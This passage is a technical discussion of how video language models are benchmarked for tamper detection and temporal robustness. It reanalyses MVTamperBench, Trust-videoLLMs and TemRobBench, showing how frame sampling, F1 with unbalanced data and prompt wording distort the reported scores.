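Random sampling removes the blind spots of a fixed grid because any frame can be drawn. *Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding* (2025) draws several random sets of frames from the same video. One random set of eight frames has about a 0.34 chance of including a frame from a one-second edit in a 20-second clip, slightly worse than even spacing. Four independent sets raise the chance to about 0.81.

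The same method then keeps only a fraction of the visual tokens, so part of a delivered frame may never reach the language model. Merging tokens can have a similar effect. If each of Gemini's 66 default tokens per frame covered an equal share of the picture, a distant person filling 1% of it would take up about two thirds of one token, and the rest of that token would cover wall and floor. The model might still detect the person, but a small altered region is easier to lose than a fully black frame, and counting both as "delivered" would hide that difference.

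### How frame count and selection change benchmark scores

More frames usually improve accuracy at first. Brkic and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 43.5% of Video-MME questions correctly from the centre frame alone and 60.9% from up to 96 frames. Accuracy peaked at around 62% with 256 frames and fell slightly with 600.

The input settings can also decide which model scores highest. In the developers' own MVBench results, InternVL3 led with 70.0%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL with 67.0% and Ovis2 with 64.9%. When Brkic and colleagues tested all three at two frames per second, Ovis2 scored 65.8%, InternVL3 65.1% and Qwen2.5-VL 64.3%. The standard error is about 0.8 points, so the three are nearly tied. Brkic and colleagues suggest that InternVL3's score fell because the new rate undersampled fast actions in short clips. This can explain only part of the drop, since two frames per second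 gives more than the original 16 frames for any clip over eight seconds, and MVBench clips average about 16 seconds.

On Video-MME-v2, increasing the number of frames from 64 to 512 raised the group score of the largest Qwen3.5 model from 30.6 to 39.1 but lowered that of the 122-billion-parameter version from 26.7 to 25.1. For both models, the chance that a sampled frame would fall within a randomly placed one-second edit would have risen from 0.10 to 0.82.

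A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's sampled frames will include a short edit. On *V2P-Bench* (2025), a test that uses visual prompts, LLaVA-Video-7B's score rose only from 50.2% with four frames to 54.0% with 32, although the larger sample is eight times as likely to include a very short edit. Zhao and colleagues' own sampler, which takes one typical and one unusual frame from each shot, selected the inserted picture in 84.7% of videos, but accuracy on Video-MME was 67.0% both with this sampler and with evenly spaced frames.

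Choosing the right frames can matter more than adding frames. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested models on counting simple events in computer-rendered videos. Supplying a few frames around every bounce of a ball raised the share of exact counts from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%, while denser regular sampling helped mainly when there were few events to count. This gain is an upper limit, because a real system doesn't know in advance where the events are. In tasks that required tracking a changing state, though, leaving out the frames between events removed context the models needed. Noticing a cut or a repetition also depends on the surrounding frames.

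### Logging the frames delivered

For each answer, a tester should record the time of every frame the model received and, if available, its resolution and the number of visual tokens. Comparing the frame times with the start and end of the edit shows whether the model received any frames from the edited part. The following invented results are for two models tested on 200 clips of 20 seconds, each with one second blacked out at a random point.

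| | Model A, 8 frames | Model B, one frame per second |
|---|---|---|
| Edits never delivered | 120 | 0 |
| Edits delivered and reported | 60 | 110 |
| Edits delivered and missed | 20 | 90 |
| Share of all edits reported | 30% | 55% |
| Share of delivered edits reported | 75% | 55% |

Model B finds more of the edits, so someone choosing between the two as they stand would prefer it. A single detection rate would not show that model A is better at recognising a black frame when it gets one, or that its developer could improve it most by supplying more frames.

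For the 120 edits that don't reach model A, it receives the same frames as it would from the clean clips. If it reports tampering in any of those clips, that is effectively a false alarm, even though someone did edit the video. If the tester asks the original questions instead, the edits can't affect the model's answers, so unchanged answers don't show that it is robust to them.

Cuts, repetitions and swaps don't alter individual frames, so the log has no altered frame to look for. People can instead examine the delivered frames and judge whether the edit is visible in them. Liu and colleagues did something similar for ordinary questions, sorting 300 inputs by whether the frames contained all, some or none of the evidence needed. At eight frames per second, reviewers judged the evidence sufficient in 278 to 291 of the 300 cases for four open models, yet the models answered only 21% to 32%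 of those correctly. Most of the errors therefore happened after the models received the frames. Sethuraman and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen, since a model may fail to encode a signal or may encode it and then override it.

The choice of frames also affects which answer is correct. *VirtueBench*, a 2026 test on long videos, samples each video at several frame counts and labels whether the question is answerable at each one. The best of 25 models correctly declined to answer more than 70% of the unanswerable questions, and the worst declined almost none. Feng and colleagues point out that this design changes the number of frames along with the evidence, so a model may be reacting to a shorter input. They avoid this problem by using inputs of equal length.

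Some commercial services don't reveal which frames they use. Liu and colleagues could not recover this information for ByteDance's Seed models, so they also ran the models on frames they selected themselves, at one per second up to 64. On those frames, Seed-2.0-Pro's accuracy was 15.6 points lower, and it dropped from first to last among the three Seed models tested. Supplying the frames makes the log complete, but the result may not apply to the service that customers use. A tester can report both results and list delivery as "unknown" for the service's own sampling.

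## Asking a model whether a video was altered

MVTamperBench tests models with the same question about every clip: does it show signs of tampering? Agarwal and colleagues released a first version in December 2024 and published the full study in July 2025 in the *Findings* volume of ACL, a large conference on language processing. The 45 models they tested scored between 0.001 and 0.879, where 1 is perfect, but a model can score 0.667 without looking at the footage.

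### Building the test

Agarwal and colleagues built the set from 3,487 MVBench clips. They made five altered versions of each clip, 17,435 in all, each with a different one-second edit at the midpoint. They call the edits dropping (removing the second), masking (covering it with black), rotation (turning it upside down), substitution (replacing it with a random piece of another video) and repetition.

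They chose MVBench because its clips show varied scenes and events that unfold over time, and because other researchers already know it. The edits stand in for interference with security cameras, edits on social media and the spread of misinformation. They gave every model the same task by fixing the length and position of the edit, and their code lets other testers change both.

The dataset leaves out clips from NTU, one of MVBench's sources, because of conflicting licence terms, so 19 of the 20 MVBench tasks remain. Its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, lists 22,122 videos, but six versions of each of 3,487 clips make only 20,922. The larger figure is six times 3,687, so it probably still includes 200 clips from the missing task.

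The prompt's list of signs, which includes blackouts and repeated frames, names four of the five edits fairly clearly, but nothing in it describes a missing second.

Testers can run the benchmark in VLMEvalKit, an open toolkit for evaluating models that take images or video. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, a second language model extracts the answer from each reply if the tester has set up access to one. Otherwise the software searches the reply for words such as "Yes" and "No". A model that described a black screen without using either word might therefore get no credit for noticing it.

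### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of altered clips that a model flags as altered. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean clips that it flags.

Suppose that a tester shows a model 100 altered clips and 100 clean ones, and it flags 80 of the altered clips and 30 of the clean ones. Its recall is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 30% and its precision is 80 out of 110, or 73%. F1 combines precision P and recall r in one number, which is high only if both are high:

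F1 = 2Pr / (P + r)

Here it comes to 0.762. If the test contains as many clean clips as altered ones, precision equals r/(r + f), where f is the false-alarm rate. Substituting that into the formula gives:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

With five altered clips for every clean one, the same steps give 10r/(5 + 5r + f). The mix makes a large difference to what a given score is worth:

| Behaviour | F1 with equal numbers | F1 with five altered clips per original |
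|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| Answers "yes" at random half the time | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 |
| Flags 80% of altered clips and 30% of clean ones | 0.762 | 0.860 |

In the five-to-one mix, a model that always answers "yes" scores higher than the useful detector in the last row. If Agarwal and colleagues had pooled all their clips this way, their best model, at 0.879, would have scored lower than a model that ignored the video.

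The paper describes its data as balanced, and the scores are consistent with that. Three models, Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-72B and Video-LLaVA-7B, each score 0.667 on all five edits. A model that always answers "yes" would get this score if each set of 3,487 altered clips were scored together with the 3,487 originals. Other combinations of recall and false alarms can also produce 0.667, but it is very unlikely that even one model would get it that way on all five edits, let alone three.

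Agarwal and colleagues describe their F1 as macro-averaged, which could mean an average over the two answers or over the five edits. The overall scores they report match the average over edits. VILA1.5-3B, for example, scores 0.457, 0.609, 0.469, 0.536 and 0.470 on the five edits, and its overall score is their average, 0.508. Averaging over the answers would give 0.333 to a model that always says "yes" or always says "no".

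### How the 45 models did

Agarwal and colleagues sort the models into low, moderate and high groups, with boundaries at 0.2 and 0.8. Thirteen models score below 0.1, 18 score between 0.35 and 0.73, and 14 score above 0.83. Of the 45 models, 27 do no better than one that always answers "yes".

Phi-3-Vision and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model score lowest, at 0.001. Under the balanced formula, a score that rounds to 0.001 means recall is between about 0.03% and 0.15%, whatever the false-alarm rate. These models therefore flagged only about one to five of the 3,487 clips for a typical edit. Almost every time, they either answered "no" or gave a reply that the software didn't read as "yes".

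Agarwal and colleagues gave a different impression of the Molmo family in an earlier description of the results on their project page. There they reported "near-perfect accuracy across all manipulations" for Molmo models and accuracy near zero for LLaVA-OneVision. But a model that always answers "no" would have 50% accuracy on balanced data, not zero. The figures make more sense as recall, meaning accuracy on the altered clips alone, which would be perfect for a model that flags every clip.

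Model size explains very little of the spread in F1 scores, which have a correlation of 0.05 with parameter count. Llama-3.2-Vision scores 0.847 with 11 billion parameters and 0.853 with 90 billion. InternVL2.5 scores 0.860 with 4 billion and 0.873 with 38 billion. In the Qwen2-VL family, the smallest model scores about 0.6, the middle one 0.009 and the largest 0.352.

The Qwen2-VL figures also show why the low correlation is weak evidence about how size relates to detection ability. A model that flagged three quarters of all clips at random would score 0.6, so the smallest model may simply answer "yes" more often than the larger ones. Agarwal and colleagues link high scores to closer integration of vision and language and to training in several stages. They may be right, but the 45 models differ in many ways, and scores within VILA1.5 alone range from 0.002 for the 8-billion-parameter version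 to 0.879 for the 40-billion-parameter version.

### Recovering the false alarms

An F1 score doesn't show whether a model's errors were missed edits or clean clips flagged as altered. The 2024 version of the paper provides that information for some models. In it, Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models and reported "accuracy" for each edit instead of F1.

If that accuracy is recall, as the project page suggests, the balanced formula gives the false-alarm rate:

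f = 2r/F1 − 1 − r

Each of the five edits gives a separate estimate of the false-alarm rate, and the estimates should agree because the same originals serve as the clean clips every time. For VILA1.5-3B, every edit implies a rate of about 28%, even though recall ranges from 38% on dropping to 56% on masking. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the five estimates lie between 22.2% and 22.3%. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if the accuracy figures measured something else.

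The calculation gives these results for six of the eight models, with a constant "yes" for comparison:

| Model | Altered clips flagged | Clean clips flagged (calculated) | Correct answers on balanced data | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria | 69% | 22% | 73% | 0.721 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 67% | 22% | 72% | 0.707 |
| Vintern-3B-beta | 60% | 20% | 70% | 0.670 |
| InternVL2-8B | 85% | 50% | 67% | 0.721 |
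| VILA1.5-3B | 44% | 28% | 58% | 0.508 |
| VILA1.5-13B | 28% | 13% | 57% | 0.391 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.667 |

In 2024, InternVL2-8B led the table with 84.8%, and Agarwal and colleagues called it the most robust of the eight models. Aria and InternVL2-8B have the same F1, but InternVL2-8B flags half of the clean clips as altered, while Aria flags about a fifth. Someone who had to check every flagged recording by hand would probably prefer Aria, especially if few recordings had been altered.

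Vintern-3B-beta answers 70% of the balanced set correctly and a constant "yes" only half, but Vintern's F1 is only 0.003 higher. The two VILA models score well below the constant "yes" F1 of 0.667, yet even they flag altered clips more often than clean ones. A model that scores below 0.667 may therefore still be able to distinguish altered clips from clean ones, but answer "yes" too rarely to get a high F1.

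Llama-3.2-11B is an exception. It flagged 55% of the altered clips in 2024, but its published F1 of 0.847 requires a recall of at least 73%. Agarwal and colleagues removed about 6% of the original clips between the two versions, far too few to explain the change, so the model must have given different answers, perhaps because of new settings or a new prompt. It moved from fifth of the eight models to first.

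### A possible clue in every altered file

A blacked-out second should be easier to notice than a cut, and for some models it is. Phi-3.5-Vision flagged 85% of the masked clips, which had a second blacked out, and 62% of those with a second removed. The published scores imply that Qwen2-VL-72B flagged masked clips about 2.3 times as often as clips with a cut, whatever its false-alarm rate.

The models with the highest scores show almost no such difference. InternVL2.5-8B has an F1 of 0.875 on each of the five edits, and MolmoE-1B has 0.842 on each. For all 14 models in the high group, F1 differs by at most 0.011 between the best and worst edits. Since each model's false-alarm rate is the same for every edit, its recall must also be nearly the same for a black screen, an upside-down picture and a cut that may leave no visible trace.

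The results for Vintern-3B-beta make it less likely that the general explanation is a ceiling effect, with models catching practically every edit and losing marks only through false alarms. Vintern-3B-beta flagged between 60% and 61% of the clips for each type of edit, so it had plenty of room to do better on the obvious ones, and it flagged only 20% of the originals. Catching practically every edit would also require models to notice cuts in scenes where nothing moves, and some models may not have received a single frame from the altered second.

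Both patterns would make sense if all the altered files shared something that the originals lack. In the rows that Hugging Face displays, the originals are .webm files and the altered versions are .mp4 files. The model doesn't see the file name, but converting a video compresses it again and can change its frame rate or size. Software may also read the two formats differently. A model could use such differences to separate altered clips from originals without detecting the edit.

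This remains a suspicion, because the displayed rows are a small part of a collection drawn from many sources. MVTamperBench doesn't include unedited copies of the originals saved with the same software and settings as the altered clips, but a tester could make them to check. If the models flagged these copies as often as the altered clips, the benchmark would be measuring the models' response to the conversion.

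### The wording of the question

Agarwal and colleagues tried three prompts on eight models. The standard prompt lists the signs of tampering. The generic prompt asks only about "tampering, manipulation, or inconsistency". The step-by-step prompt asks the same general question, but first instructs the model to check each segment for glitches, repeated or missing content and rotations, and then to look for inconsistent frames.

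The last column in the table below gives the lowest score each model could get if it flagged as many altered clips as before but also flagged every clean one. A model with a standard score of F has a recall of at least F/(2 − F). Substituting that recall and f = 1 into the balanced formula gives a minimum score of 2F/(4 − F).

| Model | Standard prompt | Generic prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Lowest score from extra false alarms alone |
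|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 0.458 | 0.466 | 0.563 |
| Aria | 0.721 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 0.440 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.721 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.440 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.707 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.352 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.193 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

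All eight models scored below this minimum on both alternative prompts. Agarwal and colleagues say that the generic prompt often led models to mistake harmless variation for tampering. False positives alone can't explain the fall, so every model must also have flagged fewer of the altered clips.

Frequent false positives don't explain the results of the models near 0.001. These models flagged almost no altered clips, so they would have had to flag clean clips far more often than altered ones. They more plausibly answered "no" to nearly everything. VILA1.5-40B's results allow for more false positives, but its recall must also have dropped from at least 78% to below 78%, and its F1 fell below the score it would have earned by always answering "yes".

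The missing list can't be the whole reason either, because the step-by-step prompt mentions repeated content, missing content and rotations, yet its scores barely differ from the generic prompt's. Both prompts end by asking about "tampering, manipulation, or inconsistency". Models may have a higher threshold for saying that a video was manipulated than for confirming that it contains a blackout. The step-by-step prompt also invites longer replies, which can make a yes or no harder to extract.

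A model's F1 can fall without the model becoming worse at telling altered footage from clean footage. Aria, for example, could still flag altered clips several times as often as clean ones but flag too few clips overall to score well. Reporting recall and false alarms for each prompt would show whether a model became worse at telling the two apart or just answered "yes" less often.

Agarwal and colleagues chose the standard prompt because it gave the highest scores and, in their view, the most consistent ones. This is a reasonable way to test what a model can do with help, and a security company could use the same list of edits. But the company would have to know which edits to list, and someone hiding a theft could choose one that isn't listed. In the corridor clip, the most effective edit is the clean cut at 0:08, which the standard prompt doesn't mention.

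### Longer edits and other positions

Longer edits were easier to detect. When Agarwal and colleagues extended the edit from one second to two, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 0.009 to 0.201, Qwen2-VL-72B's from 0.352 to 0.485, and VILA1.5-40B's from 0.879 to 0.898. If Qwen2-VL-7B's false-alarm rate stayed the same, it flagged about 25 times as many altered clips with two-second edits as with one-second edits.

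Extending the edits from two seconds to three added much less. VILA1.5-40B rose to 0.901, while LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell from 0.257 to 0.249. Agarwal and colleagues describe the top models as close to saturation. Frame sampling may also contribute, since a model that receives a frame every two seconds already gets one from every two-second edit.

The results on edit position are harder to accept. Agarwal and colleagues moved the edit to 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each clip, and every model's score stayed the same apart from differences that rounding can explain. VILA1.5-40B scored 0.879 at all three positions, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 0.352 and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 0.006. They interpret this as a sign that models track a video's coherence wherever the edit falls, but the scores aren't evidence of this for a model that flags almost nothing, such as LLaVA-Video-7B.

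The other models' scores agree too closely across the three edit positions. Moving the edit changes which part of the scene it hides and, for many clips, whether a sampled frame includes it. Qwen2-VL-72B responds to what an edit looks like, since it scores 0.544 on masking and 0.279 on dropping. Between 13 and 26 extra "yes" answers among the 17,435 altered clips would move its overall score by 0.001, and three separate runs would normally differ by more than that. The result would be easier to explain if the position setting did not change the clips the models received, or if the table repeated one run's results.

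The results for InternVL2.5-8B are also inconsistent. It scores 0.875 in the main results, second only to VILA1.5-40B, but 0.721 under the standard conditions in the duration, position and prompt experiments, where Agarwal and colleagues still list it as a high performer. Its predecessor, InternVL2-8B, scores exactly 0.721 in the main results, so the experiments may have used the older model under the wrong name. If so, VILA1.5-40B is the only model from the high-performing group with results in these experiments.

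### What MVTamperBench leaves out

MVTamperBench tests only detection, and the models never received any MVBench questions about the altered clips. Agarwal and colleagues break the detection scores down by the MVBench task each clip came from. They write that substitution and dropping disrupt the reasoning needed for counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. The counterfactual scores, however, show only how well models detected edits in clips from that task.

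They show the same confusion when they call masking the least disruptive edit because models score highest on it. The high score means that models noticed the blacked-out second more easily than the other edits. Masking could still be the most disruptive edit for someone who needs to know what happened during that second.

The clean half of the test doesn't include a separate set of ordinary edits, such as a fade, a caption or a clip trimmed for length. Some of the originals come from films and television programmes and contain cuts, but the correct answer for them is still "no". The published scores combine these videos with unbroken recordings, so nobody can tell from the results whether a model mistakes a normal scene change for tampering.

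A model also gets full credit for saying "yes" without identifying or locating the edit. It could mistake a shadow in the third second of a clip for a blackout, miss the actual edit, a repeated second in the middle, and still be marked correct. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they test only yes-or-no detection, and suggest that future tests ask for the type of tampering. Asking for the time as well would make lucky answers easier to spot.

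The edits and the prompt concern only the picture. In real footage, a missing second can interrupt speech or music, which might make a cut obvious even when the corridor looks the same before and after it. Someone can also alter the sound without changing any frames.

Agarwal and colleagues also list the small number of edits and sources as a limitation. They plan to add visual noise, shuffled frames and edits that cover only part of the picture, and they recommend including surveillance recordings and user-uploaded videos. Because of cost, they tested no closed models and no models with more than 100 billion parameters. The newest models in their results date from late 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about the systems people would use to review footage two years later.

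## Whether correct answers survive an edit

MVTamperBench leaves open whether a model that misses an edit also gets its answers wrong. A tester can find out through paired testing, asking the same question about both the clean clip and the edited one, with the same prompt and settings. A hard question or a dim scene then affects both results alike.

### Four possible outcomes

After a content-preserving edit, the same answer is right both times. Each question then falls into one of four groups:

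| | Right on the edited clip | Wrong on the edited clip |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean clip | a | b |
| Wrong on the clean clip | c | d |

If N is the number of questions, accuracy is (a + b)/N on the clean clips and (a + c)/N on the edited ones. Subtracting the second from the first removes a. The table therefore gives three measures:

accuracy drop = (b − c)/N

answer retention = a/(a + b)

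share of answers that change between right and wrong = (b + c)/N

The last measure misses some changed answers, because a model can switch from one wrong option to another and stay in group d. A tester who records the chosen options can count these switches as well.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test on still images, makes the same split and calls b "harmful flips" and c "helpful flips". For edits that have no degrees of severity, 12.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.6% from wrong to right, a net loss of 10.7 points. In that case the accuracy drop comes close to describing what happened. It can also hide nearly everything, as with these two invented models tested on 200 questions:

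| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 128 | 100 |
| Right, then wrong | 2 | 30 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 28 |
| Wrong both times | 70 | 42 |
| Accuracy drop | 1 point | 1 point |
| Answer retention | 98% | 77% |
| Changed between right and wrong | 1% | 29% |

Both models' accuracy falls from 65% to 64%. From those two figures alone, a reader can tell only that each model answered between 58 and 128 questions correctly both times, so answer retention could be anywhere from 45% to 98%.

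The edit may not have caused all of model B's changes. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and, on each run, picks at random among four options for the rest. Even if the edit had no effect, the model's accuracy would average 62.5% on both runs, but its answer retention would be only 85%. A tester can estimate this background rate of change by running the clean clips twice, or by making a trivial change such as saving the file again.

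*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) studies small image changes caused by capture, processing and transmission. It compares each model's answers on the changed images with its answers on the originals. This method also detects changes from one wrong answer to another, but it counts a model that repeats a mistake as stable.

### Trust-videoLLMs

Trust-videoLLMs is a set of 30 tests covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, used it to compare 23 models, five of them commercial. To test temporal robustness, they took 200 MVBench videos, sampled frames evenly, and dropped or shuffled frames "with a probability of 0.2". The score is the drop in accuracy, so a low or negative score counts as robust.

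The conference paper gives only rankings for this test. The scores appear in a longer version, *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), where the text and the table disagree. According to the text, the Gemini 1.5 models lost 0.0 points, Video-ChatGPT-7B 0.2 and VideoLLaMA3-7B 0.8, while the Oryx models gained 1.65 and ShareGPT4Video-8B gained 3.2. The text also describes the Claude models as having poor robustness. The table gives these figures, among others:

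| Model | Accuracy drop (points) | Rank for temporal robustness | Rank for basic video understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx-34B | −3.8 | 1 | 20 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | −3.2 | 2 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.8 | 3 | 18 |
| Video-ChatGPT-7B | 0.2 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.4 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.6 | 8 | 17 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.8 | 9 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.0 | 13 | 11 |
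| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.2 | 21 | 1 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 4.2 | 23 | 9 |

The conference paper is the better guide because its rankings match the table. Sixteen models lost more than Claude 4 Sonnet and ten lost more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores don't support the claim that the Claude models were especially fragile. The text also names Oryx-34B as a large model that struggles, although it ranks first.

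Models that rank high in one of the last two columns tend to rank low in the other; across all 23 models, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.70. This may be partly because weak models' scores have little room to fall. In two other Trust-videoLLMs tests on MVBench videos, Video-ChatGPT-7B answered only about 1% of the unaltered questions correctly, so a drop of 0.2 points doesn't show whether it is robust.

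The description of the edit is also ambiguous. If the probability of 0.2 applies to each frame, every video changes a little. If it applies to each video, about 160 of the 200 stay intact, and an overall loss of 4.2 points would mean a loss of about 21 points on the edited videos.

### What 200 questions can establish

If an edit has no real effect, a question whose result changes is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Five changes would all go the same way by chance in about 6% of tests, and six in about 3%. At the usual 5% threshold, the smallest statistically significant drop on a 200-question test is therefore six questions, or 3 percentage points, and a drop that small is significant only if no answer changes from wrong to right.

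Sixteen of the 23 scores are smaller than that, including those of both Claude and both Gemini models. MiniCPM-o-2.6 lost 4.2 points, or about eight questions, which would meet the standard only if no more than two answers changed from wrong to right. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for this test but not how many answers changed in each direction.

Even the figure of 200 is uncertain. With one question per video and a single run, every score would be a multiple of 0.5 points, but 0.2 and 0.4 are not. In a related test on 100 videos, four large models had accuracies consistent with a total of 35 questions, including 45.7%, 57.1% and 42.9%. Some models may therefore have answered far fewer questions than planned.

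Taken together, the results point to a small loss. Nineteen of the 23 models did worse after the change, and the average drop was 1.2 points. The models all answered questions about the same videos, though, so this is weaker evidence than 19 losses in 23 separate experiments would be.

Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, had the same limit with newer models. They compared ordered and shuffled frames on sets of 105 to 306 questions, and 38 of their 41 intervals for the difference included zero. The intervals had a median width of 10.2 points, so many of them are compatible with a loss or gain of several points. They warn against reading an interval that includes zero as proof that order makes no difference.

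### TemRobBench

Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark called TemRobBench in *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency*. In half of the benchmark, a model that keeps its original answer gets the question wrong. They used 562 instructional videos, which on average last 107 seconds and contain 6.4 labelled events. Software turned the labels into three questions per video, 1,686 in all, and 16 models answered them.

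For the first test, Liang and colleagues rearranged the events in a video so that, for example, someone arranges the separated wires before stripping the insulation. The model has to choose the order shown from four options: the edited order, which is correct, the original order, and two orders that match neither version.

The second test leaves the video unchanged but adds a list of its events, in the wrong order, to the prompt. The model has to identify the order in which two of the events actually happen. One of the wrong options matches the order in the false list.

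The first three score columns below concern the reordered videos, and the last three the false lists. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original video | Reordered video | Initially right, then still gave the original order | True list | False list | Answer retention with false list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 16.8 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 57.9 | 65.9 |
| InternVL-2.5 (13B) | 60.7 | 24.7 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 52.4 | 62.4 |
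| Qwen2-VL | 54.9 | 24.6 | 83.7 | 76.6 | 38.8 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 48.0 | 29.2 | 72.2 | 81.8 | 21.2 | 24.6 |
| VideoChat2 | 33.4 | 26.5 | 28.4 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 9.4 |

GPT-4o had the highest score on the original videos and the lowest on the reordered ones. Its score of 16.8% on the reordered videos is below the 25% that random guessing would give, because it so often chose the original order. Frame sampling is unlikely to be the main reason for the low score, since GPT-4o received 32 frames for an average of 6.4 events.

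Liang and colleagues call the share in the fourth column the flip rate. The name is confusing for this test because the model's answer stays the same while the correct answer changes. A tester who reused the old answer key would report GPT-4o's 82.3% as answer retention and mistake it for robustness. Under the updated key, GPT-4o correctly changed only 8.4% of the answers it had got right on the original videos.

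VideoChat2 has the lowest flip rate of all 16 models, but its scores on original and reordered videos are both close to chance. To test whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Liang and colleagues asked each question four times, moving the correct option to a different position each time, and counted a question as passed only if the model got at least three right. GPT-4o's score on reordered videos hardly changed, from 16.8% to 16.7%, while VideoChat2's fell to 3.3% and InternVideo2's fell from 25.8% to 0.7%. A model guessing independently each time would pass about 5% of questions. A model that always picks the same letter would pass none, which fits the lowest scores better than independent guessing does.

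On the false lists, the drop in accuracy is a misleading measure of robustness. VideoChat2 kept fewer than one in ten of its correct answers and GPT-4o kept about two thirds, yet VideoChat2's accuracy fell by only 8.1 points while GPT-4o's fell by 25.7. VideoChat2's drop was smaller because it went from right to wrong on 20.5% of the questions but from wrong to right on 12.4%, which offset more than half of the loss.

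However, the prompt in the clean version of this test lists the events in their true order, so a model can answer without looking at the video. Replacing the true list with a false one both removes a helpful hint and adds a harmful one. A third version with no list would show how much of the loss comes from each change.

In the reordered videos, a stripped wire still shows that someone has already removed the insulation, wherever the clip now appears. A model could infer from this that the clips are out of order and give the original sequence, which would be marked wrong. That marking is consistent, since the question is about the order in the video, but none of the four options lets the model report that the video looks rearranged.

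### Training models to use the order

Liang and colleagues also propose a training method, PanoDPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. PanoDPO adds pairs that share the same answer but differ in the input. For the video pairs, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −log σ(β[r(v) − r(v′)])

Here v is the intact video and v′ is a damaged copy with shuffled, cropped or blank frames. The term r(v) measures how much this training has raised the likelihood of the correct answer given v. The constant β is 0.1, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the likelihood of the correct answer more for the intact video than for the damaged one.

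A second set of pairs compares the plain question with one that contains misleading text. The paper describes the misleading version as the rejected one, but its printed formula reverses them. Only the formula's order would directly teach a model to keep the right answer when the prompt misleads it.

Training with PanoDPO raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score under the stricter four-round rule from 8.8% to 16.6% on reordered videos and from 11.7% to 15.3% with false lists. Instructing the model to focus on the video instead gave 8.9% and 11.3%. The trained model still failed about five out of six questions on reordered videos. Its score on the ordinary Video-MME benchmark rose from 58.2% to 60.9%, so the training did no visible harm on clean footage.

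Training with shuffled copies worked better than training with cropped or partly blank ones. But it makes the original answer less likely after a shuffle, whether or not the question depends on order. A model could therefore learn to abandon answers that are still right, and none of the reported tests check for that.

### When an unchanged answer is right

Shuffling the frames would not change the answers of a model that ignores their order, so the model would rank among the most robust on Wang and colleagues' test. On Liang and colleagues' reordered videos, it would get every question wrong that it had answered correctly before. Wang and colleagues would describe this behaviour as a strength, while Liang and colleagues would describe it as a failure to use the video.

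In Liu and colleagues' shuffling experiment, accuracy held steady on questions about whether a brief event occurred but fell on questions that require following a sequence. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 26.3% on describing actions and from 30.6% to 24.7% on reasoning about their consequences, and Gemma-4-31B's fell from 17.2% to 8.1% on counting.

MVBench mixes both kinds of question, so scoring shuffled versions with the original answers can penalise models for reading the new order correctly. This may be another reason the models with the best understanding tend to rank low for temporal robustness in Trust-videoLLMs.

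A stable total score after frames are shuffled doesn't show whether a benchmark's questions depend on frame order. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two LLaVA-OneVision models kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine video benchmarks when the frames were shuffled, and concludes that many of the questions don't require an understanding of time. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), Qwen3-VL's score on one set of emotion videos rose from 0.551 to 0.554 after shuffling. The paper makes a stronger claim, calling such results "definitive evidence" that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames.

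Stable accuracy on shuffled videos does not prove that a model ignores frame order. A single frame of a crying face may be enough to name the emotion, and if so, a model that understands order perfectly would also keep its answer. Some answers may also have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving the total about the same. Older vision-only systems lost much of their accuracy on the same shuffled videos, which shows that they relied on order but not that the task requires it. Sadhu and Cooper note more generally that shuffled frames still contain the same objects and physical clues, and they recommend including questions that people have checked to see whether content alone gives away the sequence.

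Some edits remove the evidence for an answer. When Liu and colleagues removed the frames showing the decisive events in 300 questions, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy, measured against the original answers, fell from 30.7% to 15.7%. It still gave the original answer to about 47 questions. Some of those answers may rest on clues in neighbouring frames, and the rest must come from guesses or from the kind of expectation that Sethuraman and colleagues test for. If the remaining frames don't settle the question, a model should not repeat its answer, even when that answer matches the answer key.

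### The corridor clip

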